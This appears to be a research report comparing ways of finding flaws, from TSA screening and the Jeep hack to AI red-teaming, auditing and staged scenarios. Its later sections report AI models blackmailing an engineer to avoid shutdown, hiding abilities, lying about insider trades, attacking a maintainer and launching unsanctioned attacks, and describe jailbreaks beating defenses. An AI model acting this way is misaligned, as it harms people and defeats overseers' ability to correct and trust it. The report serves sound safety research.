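Deterrence can make mediocre screening worthwhile. Schneier (2015), in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, argues that screeners only need to be good enough that no terrorist would base a plot on getting past them, so he had not worried much about earlier reports that screeners missed most weapons. But he thought a 95% failure rate was bad because "you can build a plot around" it.

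Some arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose a plot needs four people to get a weapon through, and screeners have the same independent chance of missing each one:

| Share of weapons missed | Chance that all four get through |
|---|---|
| 95% | 81% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 20% | 0.2% |

Even if screeners fail 75% of the tests, the plot still fails about two times out of three. Screening protects much less against a plot that needs only one weapon, and an attacker who is ready to die may accept worse odds than a thief would.

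Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. Screening that looks strict could put off an attacker who doesn't know how often it fails, so security theater may provide some real security until someone leaks the failure rate. This is a fair argument for keeping the results secret, but secrecy also protects an agency from the embarrassment that may get the flaws fixed.

The events of 2015 are weak evidence that it does. Roth said his office had reported problems for years without TSA acknowledging the need to correct them. In 2014, for example, it found that checked-baggage screening had not improved in five years, despite more than $550 million of investment. Government Executive's *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January’s Passenger Screening Debacle* (2015) describes a change of attitude after the leak, under new leadership. As the story broke, the Homeland Security secretary moved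 TSA's acting head to another job. However, Roth also said the secretary had demanded a plan within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results, which suggests that the private findings were alarming enough by themselves. Two years later, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again found vulnerabilities in the screeners' performance and the equipment.

### The Jeep on the highway

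Computer security researchers often embarrass companies on purpose. For the July 2015 Wired article *Hackers Remotely Kill a Jeep on the Highway*, Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep Cherokee near St. Louis while researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked it with laptops from about ten miles away. They turned up the radio, ran the wipers and then cut the transmission, slowing him to a crawl on a busy highway. Later, in a parking lot, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

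They got into the car through its entertainment system, which had a cellular connection that accepted commands from strangers. From there they rewrote the software on a nearby chip, which let them send instructions to the parts that control the engine and brakes.

Miller and Valasek had found a flaw nobody else had reported, and they had been telling Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, about their work for months. The article demonstrated a flaw they already knew about. Five days before it appeared, the company released a software fix, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer. Three days after it appeared, the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Sprint, the cellular carrier, also blocked the route the researchers had used. The private report was enough to get a fix written. The publicity probably did more to get it into cars, though the federal safety regulator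 was also pressing the company.

Miller and Valasek had tried a less dramatic version in 2013, when they took over a Ford and a Toyota from the back seat with a laptop plugged into the dashboard. The carmakers played this down because the attackers had to be inside the car. The pair then looked for a way to do it remotely, and the need to convince people led them to a more serious flaw. This fits the persuasion model, in which an audience that is harder to convince gets a more informative test.

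Many security specialists dislike this kind of work. Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, complained in his 2014 post *Junk Hacking Must Stop!* that conferences were full of people breaking into cars and household gadgets that everyone already knew were insecure. On this view, researchers choose targets that will get attention, while criminals mostly use stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws. The Jeep hack is hard to judge by this standard, because the flaw was serious and new, but no criminal was known to have taken over a moving car this way. The recall could have prevented anything from no harm to a great many deaths. The researchers also tested the hack in traffic, which put other drivers at risk for the sake of a better story.

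The train crash and the Jeep hack were both public demonstrations, but the crash was meant to show safety and the hack to show a flaw. A successful demonstration of safety gives people a reason to stop worrying and leaves engineers with nothing to fix. Demonstrating a flaw gives customers and regulators something specific to demand, and it works best when whoever is responsible for the flaw can repair it, as Fiat Chrysler could. When the demonstration in the California desert went wrong, there was no such simple repair, and the FAA's substantive research on safer fuel ended.

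### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Research on ordinary software flaws provides better evidence on this. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how quickly companies released fixes before and after the details of a flaw became public. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws, so they were not reacting only to publicity.

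That study concerns disclosure, which usually means a technical notice rather than a public demonstration such as hacking a car. It also measures when companies release fixes, but users aren't safe until they install them. Disclosure informs attackers as well as customers, so a faster fix doesn't always mean less harm.

In April 2014, the discoverers of a flaw in widely used encryption software named it Heartbleed and gave it a logo, and it became international news. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) found that popular websites patched the flaw quickly at first, but that progress leveled off after about two weeks. Even after weeks of headlines, private warnings made a large difference. When the researchers wrote to the operators of some of the machines that were still vulnerable, those operators patched at a rate nearly 50% higher than operators who had not yet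 received a message.

Neither study isolates the effect of a catchy name or a stunt. That would require comparing publicized flaws with equally severe unpublicized ones, in similar software and with equally easy fixes to install. Even then, researchers tend to name the flaws they expect to matter most, so a faster repair could reflect experts' existing view that the flaw was serious.

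## Which testing methods find more, in measured comparisons

Fast repairs help only if testers have found the flaws that matter. Critics of demonstrations assume that less visible methods are better at finding these flaws, which is called the yield claim. Software engineers were comparing testing methods on the same programs by the early 1980s, and AI researchers published several comparisons in 2025 and 2026.

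### Ten rare bugs and one common one

Suppose an airline's chatbot has eleven bugs. One makes it misstate the baggage allowance in one conversation out of 100. Each of the other ten causes a similarly serious mistake in one conversation out of 10,000. One team of testers finds and fixes the ten rare bugs, and another finds and fixes only the common one.

| | Bugs fixed | Failures left per 100,000 conversations |
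|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 1,100 |
| Fix the rare bugs | 10 | 1,000 |
| Fix the common bug | 1 | 100 |

The team that fixed one bug prevented ten times as many failures as the team that fixed ten, so a manager who counted bugs would reward the wrong team. But if each rare failure did more than ten times as much harm as a wrong baggage allowance, fixing the ten rare bugs would be better.

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) used a mathematical model to compare two ways of testing software. In operational testing, testers draw inputs at random from the mix the software will receive in use, while in what they call debug testing, testers look for bugs where they expect to find them. Both methods can reveal unknown flaws. In the model, testers fix every bug they find, and the better method is the one that leaves the software less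 likely to fail in use.

Each bug has a chance q of causing a failure on a random input in real use, and a chance d of causing one in a single debug test. After T tests, the chance that nobody has found the bug is (1 − q)ᵀ for operational testing and (1 − d)ᵀ for debug testing. Adding up all the bugs gives the failure rate that users can expect:

Operational testing: Σ q(1 − q)ᵀ

Debug testing: Σ q(1 − d)ᵀ

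Suppose the airline can run 300 tests. Operational testers would find just over one bug on average, nearly always including the common one, and would leave about 146 failures per 100,000 conversations. Suppose debug testers instead try only strange requests, each with a 2% chance of triggering any given rare bug and no chance of triggering the common one. They would very probably find all ten rare bugs but leave 1,000 failures per 100,000 conversations. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", because the testers keep finding bugs and the software hardly improves.

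### When it pays to go looking

Debug testing wins if the testers have good instincts. For a single bug, it is better whenever d is larger than q, so that a deliberate test is more likely to hit the bug than a random input is. If the two kinds of test cost different amounts, the number of tests matters too. For small probabilities, debug testing is better when:

d × (number of debug tests) > q × (number of operational tests)

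Suppose a test written by an expert costs $20 and checking a random conversation costs $1. With $1,000, a company can buy 50 expert tests or 1,000 random checks. If a bug appears in one conversation out of 500, each expert test must have more than a 4% chance of finding it to do better than the random checks.

The best method can also change as testing goes on. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one fairly common bug that debug testers are good at finding and 19 rarer ones that they almost never find. After 400 tests, debug testing has produced slightly more reliable software. Operational testing catches up after about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 it leaves a failure rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.19% for debug testing.

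Another example shows why it's misleading to ask only whether testers found something. In it, a program has one bug that causes a failure in 1% of uses and five that each cause a failure in 0.1%, and there is time for six tests. Debug testers with a 50% chance of finding each small bug have a 97% chance of finding at least one, while operational testers have a 9% chance of finding any bug. But the operational testers are more likely to get the total failure rate down to 1% (6% versus 4%). The debug testers still leave slightly more reliable software on average, so a company's choice depends on whether it wants a probable small improvement or a better chance of reaching the 1% target.

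Operational testing is nearly useless for finding very rare failures, because random inputs almost never trigger them. If one of these failures could be disastrous, the only realistic option is to look for it deliberately. Frankl and colleagues add that a deliberate search can't show that the software has become safe enough, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

These results come from invented numbers, so they don't show which method is better in practice. The model also weights bugs by frequency and ignores severity, although the same mathematics would work separately for each level of severity. For the yield claim, the model mainly shows that a method's value depends on which bugs it finds and how much testing is done. The equations have no term for whether anyone outside the company sees the tests.

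### What a clean result proves

Testers often run many tests and find nothing. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. This is the 95% upper bound. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses, which sounds reassuring until we multiply it by the number of uses. For a chatbot that people use ten million times a day, the bounds are:

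| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The true number could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but no finite sample of tests can prove that it is zero. Bertolino and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that only exhaustive testing could prove that a program has no faults. The problem is worse when each test is expensive. Ten shots at an armored vehicle without a failure would leave an upper bound of 26%.

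Even this bound relies on two strong assumptions. First, the tests have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, they learned much less than they would have from 3,000 independent tests. Second, the questions have to be representative of real use, and in AI testing they often aren't. A clean result on English trivia is weak evidence of how a system will handle medical questions in Spanish, and even weaker evidence of how it will handle attackers, who deliberately choose requests that cause failures.

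A single failure proves that a flaw exists, so demonstrating a flaw is much easier than demonstrating safety. But as with the live-fire tests, we can't tell from one striking result how often the failure happens.

### Reading code against running it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared three methods in an experiment with 74 people. Of these, 32 were professional programmers at NASA and a contractor, with an average of ten years' experience. The other 42 were advanced students, most with a year or two of professional experience or less. The four programs, which included a text formatter and a database, contained 34 known faults in total. Each person tested three programs, using a different method on each:

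- **Code reading:** work out what the program does by reading it, then compare that with what it is supposed to do.
- **Functional testing:** choose inputs from the specification, without seeing the code, and run the program.
- **Structural testing:** read the code and choose inputs that make every statement run at least once.

Among the professionals, code reading found 1.24 more faults per program than the average of the other two methods, and 1.49 more per hour. It did so even though the professionals mostly had experience with functional testing and the researchers made the code harder to read by giving it to them without comments. Functional testing found 1.11 more faults per program than structural testing.

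The students' results were different. In one group, code reading and functional testing found about the same number of faults, and both found more than structural testing. In the other group, there was no clear difference among the methods. Neither group found faults faster with one method than another. Code reading may therefore have an advantage only when the reader is experienced, though the students and the experienced programmers also worked on somewhat different programs and in different languages.

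Code reading is one of the least visible forms of testing because the program never runs. The professionals' results are therefore good evidence for the yield claim in ordinary software. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a NASA summary, also concludes that code reading finds the most errors at the lowest cost, but it seems to describe part of the same research, so it's probably not independent confirmation.

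The methods also found different kinds of faults. Code reading was best at finding faults in how parts of a program connect, and functional testing was best at finding faults in the program's flow of control. A company that used only the method that found the most faults overall would have missed some that another method was better at catching.

The testers who ran the programs noticed only about 70% of the faults that were visible in their own test output. This matters for AI testing because a model can produce far more text than anyone will read. The code readers' estimates of the share of faults they had found matched the true share fairly well, while the functional testers' estimates had no relationship to it.

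A large AI model's behavior comes from billions of numbers rather than written instructions, so nobody can read the model the way these programmers read a text formatter. Testers have to observe what it does or use tools that give a partial view of what happens inside it.

### People against scripts

The largest comparison of manual and automated red teaming comes from the website Crucible, where people try to get around the safeguards on AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges over 400 days. Users eventually solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried when they worked only by hand, and 69.5% when they used a script for at least part of the work.

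The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of automation. People chose their own method, and someone who can write a script to attack an AI model is likely to be more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. The researchers' way of classifying sessions also favors automation. They counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who typed a few requests and gave up would count as a failure of the manual approach. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the site.

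However, on some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand often did so about five times faster than the scripts. In more than half of the cases that involved automation, the user had also worked by hand on the same challenge, perhaps to find an idea before writing a program to try variations on it.

Other evidence suggests that people and programs find different weaknesses. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) observes that human testers often miss strange-looking inputs that automated searches find, and that automated searches don't naturally produce some human strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated system succeeded against one open model 75% of the time with methods people had devised, 78% with methods a program had devised, and 82% with both, a modest gain from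 combining them.

### Fixed tests against testers who adapt

A fixed test set is cheap and easy to repeat, and few people outside the field look at one. It can also be badly misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defenses for language models. Some are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop an AI agent from obeying malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search program.

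The researchers then attacked each of the 12 defenses with adaptive attacks, which changed in response to what worked. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against two defenses that add to or mark up the text a model receives, the fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The original results could all have been accurate, because the defenses did stop the attacks on the list. The mistake was to treat success against old attacks as evidence about new ones. A longer fixed list wouldn't necessarily have helped, just as testing a model on more English trivia wouldn't reveal a problem with how it answers medical questions in Spanish.

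The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, offering $14,600 for the top seven places and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and an automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison was uneven because it set many people against a single run of one program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse. Automated attackers have also had more than a year to improve since then.

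These findings count against the yield claim as a general rule. Entrants in a public contest with cash prizes found weaknesses that quiet, routine tests had missed. The project was also partly a demonstration by this report's definition, because the researchers set out to convince the field that its usual tests were too weak. They chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense, which was a sensible way both to look for weaknesses and to make their point.

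The success rates don't measure how much harm the weaknesses would cause. Nasr and colleagues tested defenses against an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they note that filters can still stop less sophisticated attackers. A company whose main problem is careless users might reasonably keep a defense that a determined expert can beat.

### Looking for planted flaws

In most AI testing, nobody knows how many flaws the testers missed. One solution is to train a flaw into a model and see whether testers can find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. An automated investigator, a small AI model, questioned each one and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers ran the investigator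 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The investigator identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which is closer to repeated sampling than to a dramatic test.

Another tool gave the investigator transcripts from staged scenarios. A program called Petri ran 106 scenarios on each model, many of them high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, and kept the 50 transcripts that scored as most concerning or bizarre. Investigators with these transcripts found the behavior in 30.9% of runs, slightly less often than those with chat alone.

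The dramatic material in the summaries seems to have distracted investigators from duller problems. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those without them. In half of the runs with summaries, investigators used their questions to follow up ideas from the scenarios, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Investigators without the summaries almost never raised these ideas.

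This is the most direct support for the yield claim among the AI comparisons, but I would give it limited weight. The gap is under five percentage points and depends on the mix of planted behaviors. If more of the models had been saboteurs, the sabotage scenarios might have come out ahead. The scenarios did help with some behaviors. For models that agree with users who are wrong, investigators found the problem in 41 of 64 runs with the scenario results and 17 without them. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, they found it in 37 runs with the scenario results and 60 without them. For the models that were hardest to investigate, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

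Using many investigators can uncover more flaws than using one. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that, working alone, found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the company ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In an earlier exercise with the same hidden goal, three of four human teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations at once and brought out seven of ten planted behaviors, but people then had to read many suspicious-looking transcripts to find the real problems.

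Reading transcripts can also mislead testers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise that AISI ran with two partners. A team of three or four people received five models, two of which were hiding some of their ability on certain tests. The organizers had given the three honest models odd but harmless habits. After 160 person-hours, the team had correctly identified one of the two models that were hiding ability, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models. The researchers attribute the mistakes to the team's reliance on transcripts and on varying its prompts, because the odd habits looked suspicious.

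The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The result shows that a careful, unglamorous search can produce confident mistakes. It doesn't give a reliable failure rate for reading transcripts, because it comes from one team facing opponents who were trying to fool it, and the team's methods had mostly worked in an easier practice round.

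Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every model that was hiding it. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding any ability, so it didn't reliably distinguish the two groups. A developer could therefore use it to remove this flaw without finding out which models had it. Taylor and colleagues caution that real cases might be harder to treat, but a method like this could prevent harm without increasing the number of flaws found.

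### A hundred products at Microsoft

Planted flaws are artificial, so a working red team's findings are a useful comparison. Drawing on more than 80 red-team operations at Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Much academic research uses mathematical searches that need full access to a model's inner workings. Real attackers rarely have this access and usually don't need it, because they can reword a request or look for a weak point elsewhere in the product.

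One of the flaws the team found was in an AI application for processing video. The application relied on an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have let an outsider reach the company's internal systems. The product's engineers updated the software and isolated it from the network. A test of the AI model alone would have missed this flaw, which was too mundane to make a good demonstration.

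Other operations were more theatrical. In one, the team connected a language model to speech software to build a working automated scam system, showing that a model with weak safeguards could deceive people by voice. The account doesn't describe any changes Microsoft made as a result. In another operation, the team tested an image generator for stereotypes by requesting scenes with a boss and a secretary, without specifying anyone's sex, and labeling the people in 50 images per prompt by hand. This work was more laborious than inventive, and repeating each prompt let the team estimate how often stereotypes appeared.

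The team moved from fully manual testing to heavy use of its own automated tool, which sends many prompts and helps score the replies. But the team still relies on people to decide which risks matter, and on specialists to judge answers about subjects such as medicine. This fits the evidence that people and programs are good at different things.

The paper is limited evidence of which methods find more flaws, because it reports the team's experience through cases picked to illustrate its lessons. It gives no figures for how many flaws each method found, how long they took to find or how many Microsoft fixed. The case of the outdated video software shows that ordinary security work can find a serious flaw in an AI product, but not that an hour of it usually finds more than an hour spent on anything else.

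### Counting flaws without weighing them

None of the experiments weights flaws by severity and frequency. Sheshadri and colleagues give an investigator the same score for noticing flattery as for noticing that a model plants security holes or serves a foreign government. Basili and Selby count a cosmetic fault the same as one that corrupts the results. The methods could have ranked differently if the researchers had measured total harm.

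Most of the experiments measured some part of the cost, but only one reported flaws found per hour of work:

| Comparison | What it counted | What it measured about cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basili and Selby | Faults found | Hours of work and computer time |
| Mulla and colleagues | Challenges solved | Time from first attempt to success |
| Nasr and colleagues | Scenarios in which an attack worked | Number of attempts |
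| Sheshadri and colleagues | Hidden behaviors identified | Equal limits on the investigator's own output, leaving out the tools |
| Taylor and colleagues | Models classified correctly | Person-hours allowed in each round |

It is difficult to compare people with programs fairly. An automated search may make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few, so counting the attempts needed for a success tends to favor the person, while measuring the time taken can favor the program. Nasr and colleagues point out that contestants vary widely in skill, so the average contestant is a poor guide to what an expert could do. A fairer comparison would add up wages, computing and prize money in dollars and measure how much harm each method prevented for the same amount.

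### Logs, complaints and retests

None of these experiments measures what testers find by reviewing records of real use, following up users' complaints, or repeating a test after a fix. These methods are among the least glamorous. They may well find many flaws, but the case for them is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

Reviewing a random sample of usage logs is close to operational testing, because the requests come from real users. If a chatbot fails once in every 1,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But if reviewers recognize only 70% of the failures they read, like the programmers who ran their own tests, the chance of catching at least one falls to 88%. Failures found in logs have also already happened to somebody, and reading people's conversations raises privacy problems.

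Relying on user complaints takes a company less work because users do the searching. Complaints should work well for failures people can see, such as a wrong baggage allowance that leads to a surprise airport fee, but badly when the user can't tell that anything is wrong. A doctor who receives a summary that omits a drug allergy may have no reason to complain until the patient has a reaction. A company that relied on complaints would therefore probably fix the flaws that annoy users most before it fixed the most dangerous ones.

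Checking whether a fix worked can take many tries, because an AI model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose a flaw appeared in one reply out of 50 before the fix. If the fix did nothing, a tester who asks the same question ten times would still have an 82% chance of getting ten good answers. To bring the chance of an unbroken run of good answers below 5%, the tester would need to ask about 150 times.

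Frankl and colleagues assume in their model that every repair works and does no damage, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs to AI systems can introduce new risks. Microsoft tested and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds. Readers can't tell how much the later rounds helped unless Microsoft publishes how many of the original flaws survived each repair and how many new ones appeared.

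## AI demonstrations and staged scenarios in case reports

Few people outside the field read comparisons of testing methods. Officials and journalists are more likely to hear about a striking event, such as a public hacking contest or a chatbot that resorts to blackmail. Some of these events are documented well enough to show who the audience was, what flaws the testers found and what anyone did about them.

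### Two years at DEF CON

About 2,500 people were in line before the AI hacking contest opened at DEF CON in 2023, according to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. The organizers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, counts 2,244 participants. Each had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, and the winners got a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. In one task, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the contestant had to persuade it to add them to the administrators' group. In another, the contestant had to get the model to claim a qualification it didn't have, such as a therapist's license.

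Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the contest's results went to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. Mislove (2023) presented the contest as the first public event of its kind in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, an article for the same office. The contest slides pair tasks with principles from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

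The contestants sent more than 165,000 messages, or about 74 each. Those totals don't show how many distinct flaws the companies confirmed or fixed. A single bad answer proves little about a chatbot, because the same request may get a good answer the next time. If a model fails in one reply out of 100, a contestant who sends 74 messages has a 52% chance of seeing at least one failure. With more than 2,000 contestants, almost any model would produce many bad answers.

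The organizers of the 2024 contest asked for better evidence. CSET (2024) describes the contest as "less flashy and more procedural". Its target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate program that filters harmful requests. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), who were on the team that ran the contest, describe the results in *To Err is AI*.

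| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Eight companies' models | One model and its filter |
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Task | Get a bad answer to a set challenge | Show that the model violates its documentation |
| Evidence needed | One conversation | Usually, proof that the failure keeps happening |
| What they produced | Over 165,000 messages | 200 flaw reports |

The judges sent most of the 200 reports back at the first review. The most common problem was that a report gave only one example of a well-known kind of failure. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for a good single example and $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. This brought in many jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the safeguards. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. One security engineer was annoyed by the judges'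 standards on both days but kept working and earned $2,350, mostly for systematic flaws.

McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports they accepted, but they paid a total of $7,400 in prize money. That included a $1,000 bonus for the engineer, so at most 12 reports can have earned $500.

The clearest repair was to the documentation. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the team changed the documentation to rule out that use. The change took little effort, but it probably didn't prevent much harm. Lawyers have already filed briefs citing cases that chatbots made up, and a lawyer who never reads the documentation will get the same answers from OLMo as before. The contest's documentation also included deliberately unachievable claims, to give the hackers something to disprove. OLMo's developer had already ruled out legal advice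 in another document, which the contestants didn't see.

The staff found a more interesting flaw while processing reports. They had expected WildGuard to block harmful requests, but it was passing them back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. This made jailbreaks easier. The hackers also found jailbreaks that the safety team had not accounted for. McGregor and colleagues expected later versions of both programs to benefit from the reports, though that expectation is weaker evidence than a list of repairs would be.

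Both events drew criticism from their own organizers. Some of the 2023 organizers acknowledged that "red teaming" was an ambiguous name for what they were doing, according to CSET. McGregor and colleagues list more practical problems with the 2024 event, which they planned in three months and ran on four separate pieces of software. Contestants had few tools for automating their attacks. They often didn't know what an acceptable report looked like, so the judges spent much of the weekend explaining it.

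Between 2023 and 2024, the contest moved away from spectacle and toward bug-finding. It also drew less than a quarter as many people in 2024. The harder task may have put some people off, although attendance also depends on space and publicity. The change shows that organizers can make a public event more rigorous if they are willing to accept a smaller crowd, but two years of one contest can't show a trend in the field.

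### An affair and a shutdown notice

The best-known staged scenario in AI safety involves blackmail. In *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, Nolan (2025) described a fictional test in which Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose engineers who appeared to be planning to shut it down. Anthropic's researchers then tried similar scenarios on models from across the industry. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that some of those models also took harmful actions in fictional scenarios about blackmail, corporate espionage and murder.

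*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the models' reasoning, which shows how one version of the scenario works. The model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the messages that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. A colleague has already tried and failed to stop the wipe through persuasion. The model can only read and send email, so its main choices are to accept the wipe or threaten Kyle.

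In a story that left Claude Opus 4 few other ways to keep pursuing its goal, the model chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic figures that skybrian quotes in *Teaching Claude why*, a page of links. That figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone while doing ordinary office work.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

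On that account the exercise was a demonstration, but it probably grew out of a search for flaws. Kutasov and colleagues explain that the Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic assessed for this sort of misbehavior during training, and that those assessments revealed the problem. As with the hacked Jeep, the researchers seem to have found a flaw and then looked for a way to make other people care about it.

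### What a chimpanzee's signs prove

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what happened. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it, and funding for ape language research collapsed.

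In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, is repeating these mistakes. They work on AI risk themselves, at AISI. They say that researchers and journalists share memorable anecdotes without saying how often the behavior occurs or what else could explain it.

One example is the story that OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser because GPT-4 couldn't.

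Summerfield and colleagues also complain about missing controls. A control is a second version of a test that differs in one respect, so researchers can see whether that difference causes the behavior. Suppose a model is told to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps working, it may be resisting shutdown, or it may simply be confused by contradictory orders. They propose comparing this with a harmless case, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavered just as often between desserts, the shutdown result would be weak evidence that it was resisting shutdown.

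Their criticism of the blackmail scenario is similar. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary materials that the story blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Without less contrived versions for comparison, we can't tell how much of the blackmail came from the model rather than the plot.

Researchers who stage these scenarios can reasonably reply that one case is enough to refute the claim that a model never lies to its user. In one experiment, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then lied to its manager about why. The team that ran the experiment said it was offering an existence proof and wasn't drawing conclusions about how likely the behavior was in practice. If the possible harm is serious, a developer shouldn't need a precise rate before looking for the cause. For very rare failures, measuring the rate would take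 too many staged runs to be practical anyway.

Summerfield and colleagues respond with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and one call isn't enough to tell which. They accept that anecdotes are useful for pointing out risks, and that careful controls take time when models improve every few months. But they think the field favors speed too much.

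The existence-proof argument supports the narrow claim that a model can produce this behavior. Researchers still need controls to learn why the model behaved that way, because each explanation calls for a different fix. The blackmailing model may have been protecting itself, following its instructions too literally, or playing the villain in what looked like a thriller.

In a later control experiment at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the character was named Claude than when it had another name, though it still misbehaved fairly often. They suspect that the model partly treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction. This supports Summerfield and colleagues' comparison to an actor playing a gangster. But it's only partly reassuring,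 since a model with access to a real email account could act out the same story and send a real threat.

An incident somewhat like the blackmail has also happened outside a test. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that submitted a change to an open-source software project. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. We can't infer from one incident how common such behavior is, but it makes the whole subject harder to dismiss as a product of contrived scenarios.

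Testers can also build a scenario around a real incident. After AI agents attacked real targets during hacking tests in the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated similar tests to see whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Comparing models in the same scenarios helps answer the complaint about controls, because a badly written scenario would affect all three models. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so the results show what the model attempts rather than what would get past the filters.

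### When the model suspects a test

People behave differently when they know someone is watching, and a language model may too. It could behave well because it recognizes a safety test, which would make it look safer than it is, or it could recognize a dramatic setup and play the role that seems to fit the story, which would make it look less safe than it is.

Suppose two models each recognize a scenario as a test in 60% of runs, and act as they would in real use in the other 40%:

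| | Misbehaves when it recognizes a test | Misbehaves in real use | Rate the testers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that plays along | 30% | 1% | 18% |
| Model on its best behavior | 0% | 10% | 4% |

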